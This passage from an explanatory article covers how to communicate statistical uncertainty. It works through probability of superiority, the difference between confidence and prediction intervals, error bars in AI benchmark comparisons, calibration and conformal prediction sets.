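where r is the correlation between a person's outcome with the treatment and the same person's outcome without it. When r is zero, this is just the probability of superiority, which is 57% for an effect the size of the boulder's. If r is 0.9 the share rises to 72%, and as r approaches 1 it approaches 100%, because everyone then gains the same amount. An ordinary trial can't measure r, since each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't.

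A question about the probability of superiority therefore has to be worded carefully. *medical effects*, an online survey on Hofman's website about a hypothetical trial of a blood pressure drug, correctly asks for the probability that a random patient from the treatment group had lower blood pressure than a random patient from the control group. The probability that the drug lowered a patient's blood pressure is different, and respondents could not work it out from the trial results in the survey.

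Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, describe a doctor who was planning a trial for high-risk coronavirus patients and assumed that the drug would raise survival by 25 percentage points. Suppose survival rose from 30% to 55%. Among 1,000 patients, the drug might save 250, while 300 would live and 450 would die either way. Or it might save 350 and kill 100. The survival rates are the same in both cases, but a patient would feel quite differently about the two drugs.

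The probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random treated patient survives and a random untreated one dies, is 0.55 × 0.70, or 38.5%. This doesn't match the share of patients the drug saves in either version, which is 25% in the first and 35% in the second.

The average effect also depends on who takes part. In another of their examples, a trial screens out most patients whom the treatment can't help, so the treatment saves 65% of participants. In a broader group, where 60% would survive without treatment and 20% would die even with it, the same treatment saves only 20%. A patient from the broader group could read every interval on the first trial's chart correctly and still expect far too much from the treatment.

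In 2023 Gelman, Hullman and Lauren Kennedy published sets of graphs meant to help people think about effects that vary. The 2026 paper outlines how researchers might test those graphs against a verbal description. In its hypothetical example, the graphs help people with little statistical training most and experts hardly at all. Given how experts did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, it would be worth including some experts in the test.

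## What follows for showing the uncertainty of models and predictions?

Hofman and colleagues asked people about simulated boulder slides. They didn't test any AI system or any model's predictions, so anything their experiments suggest about models is an inference. Part of that inference is safe, because the arithmetic of averages and individual outcomes is the same for test scores as for boulders. But few studies have come close to testing whether people misread a model's error bars in the same way.

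### Three meanings of a model's error bar

An error bar on a model's score can show how uncertain researchers are about its average score. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on models that generate speech, gives such error bars as 95% confidence intervals. The researchers resampled the test items 10,000 times and recalculated the accuracy each time, so the intervals apply to one fixed version of the model and reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test items.

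A bar that looks the same can show how much results vary between tasks or runs. Training a model again from a different random starting point, or seed, usually gives a slightly different result. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), the numbers after the ± signs are SDs across seeds.

A bar on a forecast can also show the likely range of one outcome, such as how many nurses a ward will need next Tuesday night. Someone acting on a single prediction needs this kind of bar.

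A model's "average" accuracy can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to the news site ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, but its generalized accuracy still does.

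### The range of one prediction

Linear regression, which predicts a number by fitting a line to past data, has an exact formula for each kind of interval. Both intervals are centred on the model's prediction.

| Quantity | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Average outcome at a given input | t · s · √h |
| One new outcome at that input | t · s · √(1 + h) |

Here s is the SD of outcomes around the fitted line, and t is again close to 1.96 in large samples. The term h, called leverage, measures how much noise in the data moves the line at that input. With one input variable x and n past cases,

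h = 1/n + (x − average x)² / Σ(xᵢ − average x)²

so h is smallest in the middle of the data and grows towards the edges.

The formulas follow from how regression makes predictions. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) derives the fitted line by least squares. The line's prediction at any input is a weighted sum of the past outcomes. If each outcome has independent noise with variance s², the prediction has variance s²h. A new outcome adds its own noise, which brings the total variance to s²(1 + h). With no input variable, h is 1/n, and these become the formulas for the boulders.

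With 1,000 cases, h is 0.001 at the average input, so the interval is ±0.06s for the average outcome and ±1.96s for one new outcome. Three SDs from the average input, h rises to about 0.01 and the intervals widen to ±0.20s and ±1.97s. A chart that shades only the narrower band could easily make single predictions look precise, though Hofman and colleagues did not test such charts.

The formulas assume that the relationship is a straight line and that outcomes vary by the same amount all along it. Neural networks have no equally simple formula, but their developers make a similar distinction. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses the field's terms, "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from limits in what the model has learned and "aleatoric uncertainty" for variability that more data cannot remove. These correspond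 roughly to inferential uncertainty and outcome variability.

### Two models with clearly different scores

Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 questions and score 80% and 83%. The standard error of the first score is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000), or 0.40 percentage points, and that of the second is 0.38. The 95% confidence intervals run from 79.2% to 80.8% and from 82.3% to 83.7%, which leaves a gap of 1.5 points between them.

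If the models' errors are independent, only the better model is right on 0.83 × 0.20, or 16.6%, of questions. Only the worse model is right on 0.80 × 0.17, or 13.6%. They tie on the other 69.8%, mostly because both are right.

The CIs are useful to a company choosing a model for a million similar questions. They show that the difference is very unlikely to be luck, and three points would mean about 30,000 more correct answers. The 16.6% and 13.6% matter more to someone with a single question. If the two models disagree and exactly one is right, the better model will be right only 55% of the time (16.6 / 30.2), which is even lower than the special boulder's 57%.

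Someone who uses only the better model mainly needs to know that it gets 17 answers in 100 wrong. The simple PI formula doesn't help, because it would give a range from 9% to 157%. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a count shows the uncertainty better than a bar.

In practice, two models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a hard or badly worded question can lead both to answer wrongly. The next table keeps the two scores fixed and changes only how much the errors overlap.

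| Errors | Only better model right | Only worse model right | Tie | At least one right | 95% CI for the 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16.6% | 13.6% | 69.8% | 96.6% | ±1.1 points |
| Partly shared | 8% | 5% | 87% | 88% | ±0.7 points |
| Better model's errors all shared | 3% | 0% | 97% | 83% | ±0.3 points |

The two scores and their CIs are identical in the first and last rows, and only the question-by-question results distinguish the two cases. A reader who concluded from the separate CIs that the better model never loses would be correct in the last row, where it is never wrong when the other is right, but badly mistaken in the first. A second model's opinion is also less valuable when the two models' errors overlap more.

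The confidence interval for the gap between two models' scores shrinks because the comparison is paired. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains that evaluators can take the difference between the models' scores on each question, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. Taking differences removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. For the same reason, teachers at the University of Edinburgh tell students that overlapping error bars usually don't settle whether one model is better.

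### Reporting rules and what they leave out

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, makes authors complete a checklist. In this checklist, NeurIPS (2026) asks them to explain what source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show the SD or the SE. This helps readers distinguish bars that look identical but show different things, if they look for the explanation.

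Recent guides go further and recommend CIs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, lists effect sizes with 95% CIs among ten minimum standards. A NIST draft guide to benchmark evaluations, open for comment until March 2026, recommends CIs or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that when AI companies plot error bars at all, they nearly always plot standard errors.

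This advice makes sense for ranking models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without confidence intervals or tests, a reader would have taken all eight gaps to be real.

But the intervals can be too short. Krishnamachari warns against counting a million measurements from one run as a million independent observations, and different wordings of one test question aren't independent either. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a researcher named Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard errors in the invented example were half as large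 as they should be, the correct CIs would be twice as long and would just touch.

A CI also can't show the effect of a choice that applies to every question. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes how the language model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one group's evaluation code and 48.8% with another's. The two groups' code used different prompts and extracted answers differently. Masters and colleagues also examined 50 software repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score.

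Someone relying on one answer needs to know how often the model is wrong on questions like theirs, how serious its mistakes are, and whether it would give the same answer again. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs using twelve measures of reliability. In their response to the NIST draft, they called accuracy necessary but insufficient. The boulder results suggest adding a plain count of errors to the CI, such as "wrong on 17 questions in 100". This is an extrapolation, since the boulder studies did not test counts of model errors.

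### People using uncertain predictions

There is little direct evidence, and it doesn't suggest that showing prediction intervals is enough by itself. Rollwagen and colleagues built a tool that forecast a hospital ward's care needs and staff absences for the next 30 days, with 95% prediction intervals. Nurses and shift planners tried several versions while wearing eye-tracking glasses and thinking aloud. They often misinterpreted the intervals, and seeing the uncertainty made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, so it isn't evidence of worse planning. The researchers had set the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tested how people read intervals, not how well the model estimated them.

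Giving uncertainty as a frequency may work better. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and others in which giving a model's uncertainty this way helped people judge when to rely on the model. This fits the earlier finding that "57 contests in 100" helped people value the boulder.

The best interval can also depend on the decision. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 923 people, using simulated wind forecasts instead of an AI model's predictions. Participants played grid operators who had to cut the power if the wind seemed too likely to exceed 50 miles per hour. They earned 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents whenever they cut the power, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour. With those payments, cutting the power is worthwhile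 once the chance of that much wind is above 35%.

The charts showed the middle 50% of the simulated outcomes, which the researchers call a confidence interval but which is a 50% prediction interval in the terms used here. The upper edge of this band reaches the limit when the chance of exceeding the limit is about 25%, so people could do well by cutting the power whenever the band crossed the limit. A 95% band would cross it when the chance was only 2.5%, and Fygenson and colleagues report that participants in earlier research were more cautious with 95% bands. An accurate interval can therefore lead to a poor decision if people treat its edge as a threshold.

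In their first experiment, adding a statement of how confident the forecasters were changed people's decisions. Payments depended on the simulated winds regardless of the statement, so the result shows that people use such statements, but not that they benefit from them.

Other ways of marking uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on language models' answers. Marking uncertainty at the level of tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking it at the level of relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches to check the answer.

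People may also find a forecast more persuasive when it comes with an interval. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who predicted things such as sports results and could switch to an adviser's forecast. In all but one study, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it had a confidence interval, although the difference was not always significant. These studies did not involve AI.

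A system can help people make better decisions by doing more than displaying its uncertainty. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Those limited by an AI system to a smaller set of actions did about 30% better than people playing alone, and over 2% better than the AI itself. Because the system restricted what people could do, the result is little evidence about how best to draw error bars.

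None of these studies randomly assigned people to see either a CI or a PI for the same model's predictions, which would be the direct counterpart of the 2020 paper's central comparison.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

The analogy with boulders is imperfect in an important way, because Hofman and colleagues knew the true spread of the slides from their own simulation, whereas a model's stated confidence can be wrong. A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that neural networks' classification scores look like probabilities but often aren't calibrated. If a model is right only 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, a PI or dotplot based on the 95% will overstate the model's accuracy, however clear the display is.

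Fixing this takes data on how often the model is right. One method, split conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. For a system that diagnoses skin conditions, it would work like this:

1. Set aside cases with known diagnoses that the model has not trained on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. For 95% coverage with 99 such cases, take the 95th smallest score as the threshold.
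4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the earlier cases, the list will contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time on average, but the rate can differ widely between groups of patients. For example, overall coverage would be 95% if the lists contained the true diagnosis for 99% of patients with common conditions, who make up four-fifths of the total, and for only 79% of the rest.

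Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe these sets as giving each patient a personalised measure of uncertainty. They compare this to the mistake of applying a confidence interval's 95% to one particular interval. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, so a hospital that starts seeing a different mix of patients can no longer rely on it.
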